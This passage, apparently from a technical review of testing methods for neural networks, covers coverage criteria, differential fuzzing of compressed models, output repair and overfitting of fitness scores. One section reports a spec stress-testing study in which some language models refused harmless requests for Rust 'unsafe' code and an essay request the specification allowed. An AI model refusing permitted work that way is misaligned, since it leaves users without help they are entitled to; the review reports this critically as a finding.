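Some criteria differed from the average. On the decoder-only models, the group that includes Llama-2, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 rose by 4.1 points with erroneous texts and 1.9 with harmless ones. Boundary coverage rose by 22.1 and 21.6 points respectively, so it hardly distinguished between the two sets. Many of the differences were statistically significant over five repeated samples, but even a reliable difference can be too small to help a tester decide whether to mutate a particular text further.

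#### Saturation on BERT

At low thresholds, neuron coverage was useless on BERT because ordinary texts already activated almost every neuron. The table compares the original 5,000 texts with 5,000 slightly altered versions of a small sample of them, and with the original texts plus erroneous ones.

| Threshold | Original texts | Many versions of a few texts | Original plus erroneous texts |
|---|---|---|---|
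| 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 83.0% | 65.7% | 85.2% to 86.4% |

The difference between a varied test set and a repetitive one is clear with a threshold of 0.75, but a tester couldn't see it with either of the lower thresholds. A threshold that is too low for one model can be reasonable for another. At 0.50, the original texts activated 99.9% of BERT's neurons but only 60.3% of Llama-2's.

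#### Coverage and variety

Most criteria were better at measuring variety than at detecting errors. Ren and colleagues expected the original texts to score highest, followed by a large set of altered copies of a few texts, then a smaller set of such copies. This order held in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion setting for classification and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarization.

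NLC had the worst record. Its two versions gave the expected order in only three of six classification cases and one of four generation cases. Yuan and colleagues had argued for NLC using nearly the same test on sets of images, which it ranked in the expected order every time, but that success didn't carry over to language models.

A second test compared coverage for a set of texts from one class, an equally large mixture from two classes, and a half-size set from one class. The mixture scored highest and the half-size set lowest in 30 of 33 cases. Coverage may therefore help someone choose a varied set of texts to label, even if it can't identify which texts the model will get wrong.

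#### Coverage as a guide for mutating text

Ren and colleagues also compared searches with and without coverage guidance, which FuzzInsight did not do. They began with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing verb tenses and repeating words. The guided search returned harmless texts to the queue if they raised coverage. For classification, they counted adversarial texts (altered texts that changed the model's label), and for translation and summarization they measured the fall in BLEU.

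| Guidance | Adversarial texts in 10,000 | Time | Fall in BLEU | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | Not reported | 7.11% | Not reported |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s | 7.56% | 2,146 s |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s | 7.94% | 2,990 s |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 s | 7.61% | 3,842 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s | 10.65% | 7,702 s |

The gain from neuron coverage, 15 extra texts in 10,000, is too small to mean much, since two runs of the same method could easily differ by several dozen texts. With all three criteria, the share of adversarial texts rose by 4.56 percentage points, from 15.89% to 20.45%. Ren and colleagues give this gain as 3.35% in their introduction, but the counts in their table support the larger figure.

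The combined search found 29% more adversarial texts than unguided mutation. Whether that justifies the extra running time depends on how long unguided mutation took, which the paper doesn't report. If measuring coverage lengthens a run by more than 29%, unguided mutation could find as many adversarial texts in the same time by testing more inputs, provided its success rate stayed the same.

The definitions of the three criteria cast doubt on Ren and colleagues' suggestion that the combination works because each criterion captures a different aspect of the model's behaviour. Strong activation coverage rises when a neuron exceeds its usual maximum for the first time, and boundary coverage rises then too. The combined search accepts a text if any of the three criteria rises, so adding strong activation coverage to boundary coverage lets in no extra texts. The improvement from 1,815 to 2,045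 would then have to come from neuron coverage, which barely helped on its own, or from chance.

The benefit may instead come from accumulating mutations, which may also be true of TensorFuzz. Ren and colleagues describe the baseline as random mutation of the initial texts, while the guided search also mutates texts it has already changed. Several changes in a row are more likely than a single change to alter both the label the model assigns and the meaning of the text.

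The fall in BLEU is harder to interpret than the count of adversarial texts. If the mutation replaces "cancelled" with "called off", a correct translation may also use a different phrase, which will lower its BLEU score. Ren and colleagues report no human check of the mutated texts or the resulting translations and summaries.

### Disagreement between language models

Measuring coverage requires access to a model's internal activations, which outsiders don't have for many leading language models, but they can still compare the models' answers. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) compared answers from twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to look for gaps and contradictions in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

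Zhang and colleagues began with a list of 3,307 values, such as "task adherence", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three language models then wrote user requests that made it hard to satisfy both values in a pair. The models also wrote two versions of each request in which the user clearly favoured one of the values. One request asked for a confident paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would halve its IT costs, with no caveats. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests.

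Comparing the answers word by word would have been pointless, because any two models phrase a long answer differently. Instead, a language model wrote a scale of possible responses for each request, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and then placed all twelve answers on the scale. For a request x and a group of models M, the disagreement score is

D(x, M) = max(s₁, s₂),

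where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the group's scores for the two values. A request passes the filter if D is at least 1.5.

If six models score 5 and six score 2 on one value, the standard deviation is 1.5 and the request passes. If eleven score 5 and one scores 0, the standard deviation is only about 1.4, so the request fails unless the models differ more on the other value. The score therefore favours requests that split the models into sizeable groups and can miss a single model that differs greatly from the rest.

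Here disagreement only filters finished requests and helps choose among similar ones. It doesn't guide the search, because no score goes back to the models that write the requests. A guided version could rewrite the highest-scoring requests and keep any change that raised D, but each attempt would need twelve new answers and twelve new ratings. It might also have limited room for improvement, since more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests in one subset already produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

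Zhang and colleagues checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification to find out whether disagreement points to real problems. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. An answer failed if the judges found that it broke the specification or couldn't tell whether it did. Each column below covers 1,000 requests.

| Result | Random requests | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
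|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The first row is weaker evidence of a problem in the specification than the second, because when five answers differ widely, at least one is likely to break a rule. In the second row, five different answers all failed. Someone reviewing 1,000 requests selected by disagreement among the OpenAI models would find about 51 such cases, compared with 11 in a random sample of the same size. The filter is useful, but about 95% of the requests it selects don't show this kind of failure.

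Each pair of judges agreed on only about 70% of answers, and one judge failed 48.1% of the answers while another failed 35.5%, so the failure rates depend on which models do the judging. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the specification, which suggests that its wording is unclear.

Some disagreements revealed clear mistakes. When a user asked for code using "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language Rust, the larger models refused, while the smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless. Other disagreements were between answers that the specification allowed, much as the C standard sometimes allows two compilers to behave differently. For example, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to build a firearm from household items, but only some suggested other ways for the user to stay safe.

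As with classifiers, disagreement can't reveal behaviour that all the models share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, the refusals conflicted with the specification's rules on presenting different points of view. A filter for high disagreement would have discarded this request.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looks for patterns in how two language models' answers differ, rather than for individual prompts on which they disagree. It gives both models the same 1,000 prompts from a collection of real conversations, then uses automatic methods to describe the differences in statements such as "Model A does X more than Model B". It evaluates these descriptions on a separate set of 500 prompts. It does not use disagreement to guide or filter the choice of prompts. Looking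 for patterns across many answers reduces the effect of chance differences in wording, but a fixed set of prompts can miss a difference that appears only on rare requests.

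## What the generated inputs are used for

The results of a search can help a developer choose between compressed models, because inputs that make a compressed model disagree with the original are much harder to find for some models than for others. The inputs can also be used to train a small classifier that corrects a compressed model's outputs, or to retrain the network that made the errors.

### Ranking compressed models

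A developer who compresses a model usually tries several settings, such as pruning different layers, and keeps the copy with the best accuracy. When the accuracies are nearly equal, Tian and colleagues suggest comparing how many queries DFLARE needs to find an input on which each copy disagrees with the original. A copy that takes more queries should behave more like the original.

They first tried this on networks altered by known amounts. They raised or lowered between 10% and 50% of the weights in LeNet-5, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each by a tenth of its value. DFLARE needed fewer queries as the share of altered weights grew, with correlations of −0.972, −0.967 and −0.977 for the three networks.

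Each correlation comes from only five settings, so it shows little more than a steady decline. For example, a number that halved at every step would have a correlation of −0.93. Tian and colleagues also assumed, but didn't measure, that altering more weights makes the two models disagree more often on ordinary inputs.

In their second test, which is closer to a real decision, they trained a VGG-16 network to 86.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and made thirteen compressed copies, pruning a different convolutional layer in each. The copies' accuracies ranged from 86.24% to 86.37%, a difference of only 13 images in 10,000. The number of queries needed to find a disagreement differed clearly, however, and was generally lower for copies with an early layer pruned than for copies with a late layer pruned. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend pruning one of the last two layers.

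DiffChaser showed the same trend but needed far more time and queries. For the copy with its second layer pruned, DiffChaser took 6.1 hours and about 2.4 million queries on 500 seeds, compared with 8.9 minutes and 73,320 queries for DFLARE. Since the two tools use different scores, the ranking probably doesn't depend much on the score. It could still depend on the mutations, because both tools use the same six noise and blur operators.

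### Search effort and the frequency of disagreement

A developer usually wants to know how often a compressed model will disagree with its original in use. Search effort instead measures how many mutations it takes to turn a typical seed into an input on which the two models disagree. Suppose one compressed copy of a photograph classifier disagrees with the original on most night-time pictures, and another disagrees only on pictures covered in random specks. A search that adds noise would quickly find the second copy's disagreements and might never find the first's, although the first copy would cause far more trouble for someone taking pictures at night.

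Some of Tian and colleagues' figures suggest that the two quantities are related. For three of their quantized models, they also counted disagreements on the 10,000 ordinary test images.

| Original model | Disagreements in 10,000 test images | Average DFLARE queries |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (digits) | 5 | 117 |
| LeNet-1 (digits) | 9 | 84 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 62 | 30 |

Among the three models, the more disagreements a model had, the fewer queries it took. But three models are too few to establish a rule, and the largest difference is between a photograph classifier and two digit classifiers. The thirteen VGG-16 copies would be a better test if someone also counted their disagreements on ordinary images.

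How often the models disagree also depends on the images. In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, one 8-bit copy of LeNet-1 disagreed with the original on 14 ordinary test digits and on 542 digits with simulated fog. Across all the models and altered test sets in that study, the copies disagreed with the originals more than on the ordinary images in 82% of comparisons.

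Changing the test conditions can even reverse the ranking of two models. The study compared two 8-bit copies of ResNet-20, one made with TensorFlow Lite and one with Core ML. On ordinary images, the TensorFlow Lite copy disagreed with the original 456 times and the Core ML copy 181 times. With Gaussian noise, the counts were 343 and 499. A tool that mutates images with noise might therefore rank the TensorFlow Lite copy higher, even though the Core ML copy was closer to the original on ordinary images.

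A developer who has unlabelled data from real use can run both models on it and count the disagreements. Search effort is more useful when disagreements are too rare to count reliably. The difference between 5 and 9 disagreements in 10,000 images could easily be due to chance, whereas DFLARE provides a measurement for every seed. A developer who relies on search effort should choose mutation operators that resemble the conditions the model will face.

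### Correcting a compressed model's outputs

Once a model is installed on a phone, a developer often can't retrain it. Tian and colleagues built DREPAIR to correct the model's outputs instead. DREPAIR is a small neural network with one hidden layer that runs after the compressed model. It takes the compressed model's probability vector g(x) and predicts the label that the original model f would have given.

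To train DREPAIR, Tian and colleagues collected the compressed model's probability vectors for 500 seeds and for the 500 triggering inputs that DFLARE had made from them. They used the original model's label for each input as the target. If the compressed model tends to return a particular mix of probabilities for "4" and "9" when the original model predicts "9", DREPAIR can learn to output "9" whenever it receives that mix.

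DREPAIR never receives the image, so it must give the same output for any two images with the same probability vector, even if the original model labels them differently. It also learns to copy the original model's mistakes, because it is trained on that model's labels rather than the correct ones.

In each round of testing, Tian and colleagues trained DREPAIR on four-fifths of the data and tested it on 100 held-out seeds and 100 held-out triggering inputs. Averaged over the 21 pairs of models, DREPAIR removed the disagreement for 32.73% of the triggering inputs and created a new disagreement for 4.17% of the seeds. The best net result was a 48.48% reduction in disagreements for a pruned LeNet-4, with no new ones created.

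The paper's table gives an average net reduction of 28.56% (32.73 minus 4.17), but its text gives 30.16%. The second figure is the average for the 18 digit and CIFAR-10 pairs, without the three ImageNet models, so it may come from an earlier version of the experiment.

Either average gives too favourable an impression of how DREPAIR would perform in use. Half of the test inputs were triggering inputs, whereas disagreements on ordinary images are often rare. When the two models nearly always agree, DREPAIR has few disagreements to remove and many correct matches to spoil. Let d be the share of inputs on which the models disagree, r the share of those disagreements that DREPAIR removes, and i the share of agreements that it turns into disagreements. The total number of disagreements falls only if

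r · d > i · (1 − d), which means d > i / (r + i).

At the average rates, d would have to exceed 4.17 / (32.73 + 4.17), or 11.3%. The following table applies each model's own rates to its disagreements on the ordinary test images, assuming DREPAIR removes natural disagreements as often as generated ones.

| Original model | Disagreements before | Expected to be removed | Expected to be created | Expected total after |
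|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 9 | 2.8 | 36.0 | 42.2 |
| LeNet-5 | 5 | 1.2 | 12.0 | 15.8 |
| ResNet-20 | 62 | 9.3 | 51.7 | 104.4 |

DREPAIR would probably make all three compressed models less faithful to the originals on ordinary images. The exact totals are uncertain because new disagreements were rare in the tests, with only 3 in 2,500 checks for LeNet-5. Training DREPAIR on a more realistic mixture of inputs might help by making it override the compressed model less often.

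Tian and colleagues ran DFLARE again on six of the models repaired by DREPAIR (the three with the best net results and the three ImageNet classifiers). It still found a triggering input for every seed, but the search took between 1.46 and 4.54 times as many queries as before the repair. For the pruned network called CNN, the average number of queries rose from about 23 to 102.

### Retraining the network

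*DeepXplore* describes an early test of generated inputs as training data. Pei and colleagues trained three LeNet digit classifiers on 60,000 images, then added generated inputs in batches of 100, labeling them by majority vote among the networks. For comparison, they added equal numbers of adversarial examples or randomly chosen test images. The networks trained with DeepXplore's inputs gained 1% to 3% more accuracy on average than those trained with either alternative.

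The randomly drawn images in this experiment were unaltered. After training on 60,000 ordinary digits, another hundred are unlikely to improve a network much, while almost any unusual digits might. The result therefore supports adding altered images but doesn't show that DeepXplore's objective chose better ones than random mutation would have. The 3-point gain is also puzzling, because the LeNet models in Tian and colleagues' experiments were already about 98% to 99% accurate on ordinary digits, which leaves no room for a gain that large.

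The same paper describes using generated inputs to find bad training labels. Pei and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the "9"s in the digit dataset as "1"s, then trained one LeNet-5 on these labels and another on the correct ones. DeepXplore generated images that the first network classified as "1" and the second as "9". They then searched the training data for the images most similar to the generated ones and identified 95.6% of the mislabelled digits. The method needs a second network trained on clean data, which a developer who suspects bad labels may not have.

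Retraining can also replace old disagreements with new ones. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* added to the training data images on which the original and quantized models disagreed, trained the original model for another five or ten passes through the data, and quantized it again. The new disagreements kept the total from falling. The added images came from existing test sets, so retraining on a much larger number of generated inputs could give a different result.

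### Coverage and retraining for person detection

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) directly tested whether coverage helps to choose inputs for retraining detectors for crowded scenes. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, they trained YOLOv3, a network that draws a box around each person in a photograph, on 10,000 images and set aside another 5,000 labelled images for finding failures.

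A detector can find some of the people in a picture and miss others, so comparing labels doesn't work. The experiment used mean average precision (mAP), which rises when a detector finds more of the people and raises fewer false alarms. An altered image counted as a failure if its mAP was at most 60% of the original image's, or at most 30% under a stricter rule. In some versions, the altered image also had to have higher coverage than the original, measured by neuron coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, or the last two together.

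The researchers altered images in two ways. Natural mutations changed properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, or flipped, shifted or resized the picture. Adversarial mutations used Daedalus, an attack that makes a detector report many false boxes. For each kind of mutation, the researchers retrained eight networks on failures that met a coverage condition and two on failures chosen without one.

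The table shows the average improvement in mAP relative to the original detector. The corrupted images contain distortions from a separate robustness benchmark.

| Mutations used for retraining | Test images | With a coverage condition | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Ordinary | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Natural | Corrupted | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Natural | Adversarial | 60.2% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 26.4% | 27.2% |
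| Adversarial | Corrupted | 35.9% | 36.0% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 63.5% | 67.2% |

These are relative gains, not percentage points. On ordinary images, for example, mAP rose from 43.45% to about 55%. The 36.0% figure is the average of the two individual results, although the paper's summary table lists 36.38%.

The networks retrained without a coverage condition did slightly better in five of the six comparisons. Each average without coverage comes from only two networks, so this is weak evidence that coverage does harm. The two networks retrained without coverage on natural mutations improved by 58.3% and 68.6% on adversarial images, a wider gap than in any of the six comparisons. Pavlitskaya and colleagues conclude only that they found no benefit from coverage.

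In these experiments, the tool picked and altered images at random and used coverage mainly to decide which failures to save. With natural mutations, coverage also influenced the search somewhat, because five later rounds mutated the failures saved in the first three. The result is therefore better evidence about which failures make good training data than about whether coverage helps to find them. It is consistent with what Yang and colleagues found for retrained classifiers.

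The large gains on ordinary images may have little to do with finding failures. The original detector had never trained on the 5,000 reserved photographs, and the natural-mutation runs saved both the altered image and its original. Retraining therefore gave the detector new people and scenes to learn from. Retraining another network on the same number of randomly chosen, unaltered reserved photographs would have shown how much of the improvement came from more data.

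### The missing comparison with random mutation

Vekariya and colleagues reported gains from retraining in 2026, but their experiments had no unguided runs, so the results can't show whether guided searches produce better training images than random mutation. Researchers could test this by retraining copies of one network on equal numbers of images from matched guided and unguided searches. Half of the copies could use only images that caused errors and half could use any mutated images, since images that cause errors may be more useful for training however a tool finds them. Researchers would also need to test the retrained networks on kinds of distortion that neither search had used, because a network could otherwise score well simply by having learned to recognize the mutation operators.

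## How a score can overfit to particular models or datasets

Researchers usually develop a fitness score and test it on the same few networks and image datasets. The score may overfit, meaning that it works only because of something peculiar to them, such as the black backgrounds of the MNIST digits, and fails elsewhere. A separate problem is that an image generated for one model may cause no error in another. A tool can have either problem without the other. For example, the images it generated for one model may all fail to cause errors in a new model, while the tool, using the same score, can still find new images that do within seconds.

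### Four things a score can depend on

Inputs that make two models disagree lie between the models' decision boundaries, and this region is different for each pair of models. Suppose a picture changes from "cat" to "dog" as it gets brighter, and the original model switches labels at a brightness of 0.500. One compressed copy switches at 0.503 and another at 0.498. At a brightness of 0.501, the original disagrees with the first copy but not with the second. How well a score works can also depend on the pair. *DeepXplore*'s objective works on separately trained networks but is almost flat when one network is a quantized copy of the other.

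The dataset affects how confident a network is and how much each mutation changes an image. If a digit classifier gives nearly every image a top probability of 0.999, a score based on output divergence barely changes until the search gets close to a decision boundary. A digit image has 784 pixel values and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072, so a tool that alters individual pixels has many more combinations to try on the photograph.

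Fixed settings cause problems because the scales they apply to differ between networks. Examples are the threshold t in neuron coverage, the distance L in TensorFuzz and the tolerance δ in DFLARE. Ren and colleagues found that a threshold too low for BERT can be reasonable for Llama-2.

Tuning a setting can also make a useless score look good. Suppose a score has no effect, and its developer tries 20 settings, running each once. Each run finds about 1,000 errors, with a standard deviation of 30 due to chance. On average, the best of the 20 runs will find about 1,056 errors. The developer could report a gain of nearly 6%, but repeat runs with that setting would average about 1,000 errors.

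Finally, a score can only be used to select among the changes that the mutation operators make. When Wei and colleagues mutated Java programs, selecting by the number of newly activated neurons mostly favoured operators that insert unreachable code. Without those operators, there would have been far fewer changes to select from.

### DFLARE without its novelty term

DFLARE's score is the difference between two models' top-1 probabilities plus a small bonus for unfamiliar outputs. Tian and colleagues removed the bonus and reran the search on all 21 pairs of models. The average success rate fell from 100% to 83%, but the results differed greatly between datasets. The next table groups them by dataset and includes the experiment in which the tool chose mutation operators at random. Each ratio is the number of queries relative to the number the full tool needed, averaged over the pairs.

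| Dataset | Pairs | Success without novelty | Query ratio without novelty | Query ratio with random operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 66.5% | 137 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.9% | 2.3 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 71.7% | 11 | 1.14 |

Removing novelty from DFLARE hardly changed its success rate on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the search without novelty failed on a third of the seeds and took more than a hundred times as many queries when it succeeded. Choosing operators at random made no difference on average on CIFAR-10. A team that had tested DFLARE only on CIFAR-10 might reasonably have dropped both features.

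The success rate also varies with the model pair. Three of the digit pairs use LeNet-5 networks, and their success rates without novelty were 39%, 60% and 94%. The overall average therefore depends on which pairs the benchmark includes.

The labels on nine of the CIFAR-10 rows in the paper's table appear to be in the wrong order, so the table can't be used to compare compression methods. For example, the row for a distilled PlainNet-20 lists a time of 0.809 seconds, or 1.72 times the full tool's time. That would put the full tool at 0.470 seconds, which is its time on the quantized copy, whereas it took 0.029 seconds on the distilled copy. The order of the labels doesn't affect averages over a whole dataset.

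#### Possible explanations

One possible reason for the difference is that the tolerance δ is 0.001 for every pair. Suppose two digit networks are so confident that the difference D between their top-1 probabilities is 0.0004 on the current best image and 0.0001 on a new one. Without novelty, the tool rejects the new image. With novelty, the new image scores 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and the current best scores 0.4 (assuming it no longer counts as new), so the tool keeps the new image. On a less confident pair, D might be 0.060 for the current best and 0.040 for the new image. The scores with novelty are then 60 and 41, so the tool still rejects the new image.

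If this explanation is right, the same formula mainly rewards novelty when a model is confident and divergence when it is uncertain. The digit networks are probably more confident than the original CIFAR-10 networks, since their accuracy is 98% to 99%, compared with 87% to 91%. But confirming this would require typical values of D, which Tian and colleagues don't report.

The explanation fits ImageNet less well. Tian and colleagues list the ImageNet networks as 93% to 96% accurate, but these look like top-5 accuracies, which count an answer as correct if the right label is among the five likeliest. Such networks usually have a top-1 accuracy nearer 80%, so there is no clear reason to expect them to be more confident than the CIFAR-10 networks.

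If the explanation is right for digits, DFLARE accepts almost any unfamiliar image when testing digit models, and its search is close to unguided mutation in which each change builds on the last. An unguided run might then do nearly as well. Tian and colleagues removed novelty and operator ranking in turn, but never D, so their experiments don't include an unguided run.

The CIFAR-10 pairs may also be easier. With its full score, DFLARE needed about ten queries or fewer on eight of them, which left little time to get stuck. But this can't be the whole explanation. With the full score, DFLARE needed a similar number of queries for an 8-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 (30) and a quantized LeNet-4 on digits (28), yet without novelty its success rate stayed at 100% on the ResNet-20 and fell to 61% on the LeNet-4.

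At the speed of the successful searches without novelty, the 180-second time limit allows about 24,000 to 69,000 queries on the digit pairs, but only 1,700 to 3,600 on the ImageNet pairs. Some of the failed ImageNet searches may therefore have needed more time, whereas the failed digit searches had probably reached a point from which no mutation could raise D.

Anyone with the public code could test these ideas by recording D throughout each search, giving every pair the same number of queries, and rescaling δ to the typical change in D on each pair. If confidence is the reason, a smaller δ should reduce novelty's effect on digits, because small differences in D would then outweigh the bonus.

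### Replaying generated inputs on other models

*GIST* (Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol, 2023) directly tests whether inputs generated for one model are useful on another. In its setting, a tester has several networks, each with its own generated test set, and must test a new network for the same task. The tester reuses an existing set instead of generating more inputs.

They measure success by how much of the new model's own generated set the borrowed one can replace. Let F_O be the types of fault that the new model's own set would reveal in it, and F_R the types that the borrowed set reveals in the same model. The share recovered is

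|F_R ∩ F_O| / |F_O|.

If the model's own set would reveal 20 types of fault, and the borrowed set reveals 15 of them plus 10 others, the share is 75%. This measure excludes the 10 others, so it may understate how useful a borrowed set is.

The method defines fault types by clustering misclassified inputs by the new model's internal features, together with the predicted and correct labels. A second version of the measure replaces fault types with the sections used in k-multisection neuron coverage.

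The tester can't calculate either share, because the new model has no generated set of its own yet. Tambon and colleagues therefore look for a measure of similarity between models that predicts the overlap. They treat each existing network in turn as the new model and check whether more similar networks provide better test sets for it. They try six measures, including the difference in accuracy, the share of training examples on which two models disagree, and several comparisons of internal features. If a measure predicts the overlap well, the tester can use it to choose a set for the new model.

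The experiments used five network designs for CIFAR-10 photographs and five for film reviews. Tambon and colleagues trained each design ten times from different random starting weights, which gave 100 networks. They generated 1,000 images for each photograph classifier with each of two generators, and about 400 texts for each review classifier with a third generator. When they tested a network, they excluded every other network of the same design, because someone testing a new design wouldn't have those.

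Among the text models, the best match for BERT was usually DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from it, and the best match for RoBERTa was usually XLNet. Tambon and colleagues conclude that similarity can help a tester choose a good set, and that borrowing sets becomes less work than generating them as the number of models grows. Which similarity measure worked depended on the generator and on what the tester wanted to recover, so the check would have to be repeated for each new generator.

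This is good evidence that generated inputs can carry over between models, but weak evidence about the scores discussed so far. One image generator uses the classifier's loss to guide its changes, and the other alters features inside a generative model. Tambon and colleagues avoided fuzzers guided by neuron coverage because of its known weaknesses. They also count the errors of one model at a time, not disagreements between two.

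According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), adversarial inputs made for one network often fool networks with other designs or training data, as well as other kinds of classifier. The survey also reports that different models' decision boundaries tend to align, although one group found a counterexample to the idea that transfer is an inherent property of neural networks. Aligned boundaries help one model's errors transfer to others, but they also make disagreements between models rarer.

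None of the studies of compressed models discussed here tried the triggering inputs found for one pair on another. With 500 triggering inputs for each of Tian and colleagues' thirteen pruned copies of VGG-16, running every copy's inputs through the other twelve would take only 78,000 model runs. If most of the inputs worked on several copies, they would point to weaknesses that the copies share, perhaps near the original model's decision boundary. If hardly any did, each set would be evidence about only one copy.

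### Scores applied to new data and new architectures

To test directly for overfitting, researchers would tune a score on one dataset and then evaluate it, unchanged, on another. None of the main studies does exactly this, so the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from researchers who applied an existing score or tool to a new kind of data.

The clearest case is NLC, a criterion based on how neuron outputs vary together. It reliably ranked sets of images by variety but often failed with text. Before Ren and colleagues tested it on text, the few attempts to apply coverage criteria to text had mostly used older recurrent networks. Ren and colleagues' experiment differed from the earlier image experiments in architecture, data and mutations, so the cause of NLC's failure to carry over to text is unclear.

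DiffChaser also looks less effective outside its developers' own experiments. It succeeded on most seeds with their small digit and photograph classifiers, but on few when Tian and colleagues ran it on ImageNet. On hyperspectral images, Haj Yahmed and colleagues found that their own tool's success rate was on average four times DiffChaser's. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, DiffChaser must have succeeded on at most 25% of seeds in at least one of their comparisons.

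These two results are suggestive, but both come from teams presenting a competing tool. Tian and colleagues used DiffChaser's default settings, which its developers presumably chose for smaller images. A fair test of DiffChaser's score on large images would tune the population size and time limit on a separate set of models before measuring success.

Changing the dataset can also change which score is best. In fuzzing experiments by Yuan and colleagues, cluster coverage did far worse than random mutation on CIFAR-10 but better on ImageNet. The experiments' counting rules exaggerate the gap, but a tester who chose a criterion from the CIFAR-10 results alone would have ruled out one of the best for ImageNet.

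The evidence that a score generalizes across models and datasets is better for DFLARE than for most tools. DFLARE used δ = 0.001 on all 21 pairs and found a triggering input for every seed. It also worked on speech with different mutations, so its score isn't limited to one dataset. But Tian and colleagues tested no other value of δ, and they don't report how they chose it or whether they set aside any pairs while developing the tool.

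These gaps exist partly because of what researchers choose to measure. In their survey of 89 papers, Guo and colleagues list 16 studies of how a coverage criterion's settings affect it, 10 of the choice of layer, and only one of how coverage differs between models. Many papers run experiments on several networks, but usually to show that a method works on all of them. They don't choose the settings on some networks and then test them on the others.

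### Circularity in retraining experiments

Retraining experiments can overfit in a similar way if the same process produces both the retraining images and the images used to measure improvement.

Vekariya and colleagues retrained each network on the failures found with one coverage criterion and tested it on five separate sets found with other criteria, so the large gains don't depend on using the same criterion for both. But every set came from the same mutation operators, such as fog, rain, blur and brightness changes. A network that learned to ignore the tool's artificial fog would improve on all five test sets but might do no better in real fog.

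The retraining and test sets also share seeds, so the fuzzer may turn one photograph of a traffic sign into a foggy image for retraining and a rainy image for testing. The network can then get the rainy image right partly because it was trained on that photograph with its label.

This overlap also affects the check on ordinary images. Vekariya and colleagues treat the original test set as independent because they didn't retrain on it directly. However, the seeds were all the test images the network originally classified correctly, so they retrained it on altered copies of those images. This should help the network keep classifying the originals correctly, and could hide drops in accuracy that would appear on new photographs.

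It can't explain all the results, though. Accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 test set rose by more than 3.6 percentage points, or more than 360 images. The network already classified all the seeds correctly, so the increase must come from images it had misclassified, none of which were seeds. That part of the improvement is real, at least for images from the same dataset.

DREPAIR, the small network that corrects a compressed model's outputs, has a similar problem. Tian and colleagues kept its training and test inputs separate, but DFLARE had generated all the triggering inputs in both groups. They then tested the repaired models by running DFLARE again. These experiments show how well the repair handles disagreements that DFLARE finds, but not those caused by a rotation, a different camera or poor lighting.

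Such improvements don't always carry over to other kinds of inputs. Yang and colleagues found this when they used DeepHunter's images to test networks retrained on gradient-based examples. The person-detection study by Pavlitskaya and colleagues was better designed to check this because it also used a separate benchmark of distorted images.

To avoid the circularity, researchers should divide the seed photographs before the search begins, so that none contributes to both retraining and testing. They should also hold out whole groups of operators, for example by retraining on blur and noise and testing on fog and rotation.

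### When a test does not need to transfer

A developer about to release one compressed model may not care whether a score works on other models or datasets. If the compressed model and the original label an image differently, they disagree on it, no matter how the search found the image. This is a good reason to accept a narrow test, provided that the developer tests the exact pair due for release and judges each disagreement individually. The developer can call a disagreement an error only if the image is valid.

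The defence also works better when the search is fast. DFLARE needs about 25 queries per seed, so a developer who compresses a model again can generate a new set of inputs. Reusing old inputs, as Tambon and colleagues propose, makes more sense when generation takes hours.

A score can mislead a developer who treats a lack of findings as reassurance. Without its novelty term, DFLARE found no disagreement for about 61% of seeds on the 8-bit copy of LeNet-5, but with the full score it found one for every one of those seeds. A developer who had only the reduced score might have concluded that the copy was faithful to the original around most of them. An unsuccessful search may mean that the models are very similar or that the score doesn't suit them, and the developer can't tell which from the result alone.

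A score can also bias comparisons between models. Tian and colleagues rank compressed copies by the number of queries needed to find a disagreement, which assumes that the search works equally well on all of them. If pruning one layer makes a copy more confident, the balance between divergence and novelty changes, and the query count may change for that reason alone. This is less of a concern for the VGG-16 copies, because DiffChaser produced similar results on them.

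A developer who keeps triggering inputs as a permanent test for later versions has a similar problem. The stored inputs lie between the decision boundaries of two particular models, and the next version may agree with the original on all of them while disagreeing on thousands of others. The stored inputs can help check that an old fault hasn't returned, which is why software teams often keep old failing tests, but passing them is weak evidence that a new copy is faithful to the original.

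This defence doesn't work for a paper that recommends a score for general use, because readers will apply the score to models the researchers never tested.

### A held-out check

Machine-learning researchers detect overfitting in a model by testing it on data they kept out of training. They can detect it in a score the same way, by keeping whole models, datasets and groups of operators aside for testing.

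1. Choose the settings on a development group of models, then fix them. If a setting has to vary between networks, fix the rule for calculating it. For example, δ could equal the median change in D over the first 100 mutations on each new pair.
2. Run the score on the models, datasets and operators kept aside, without any further changes.
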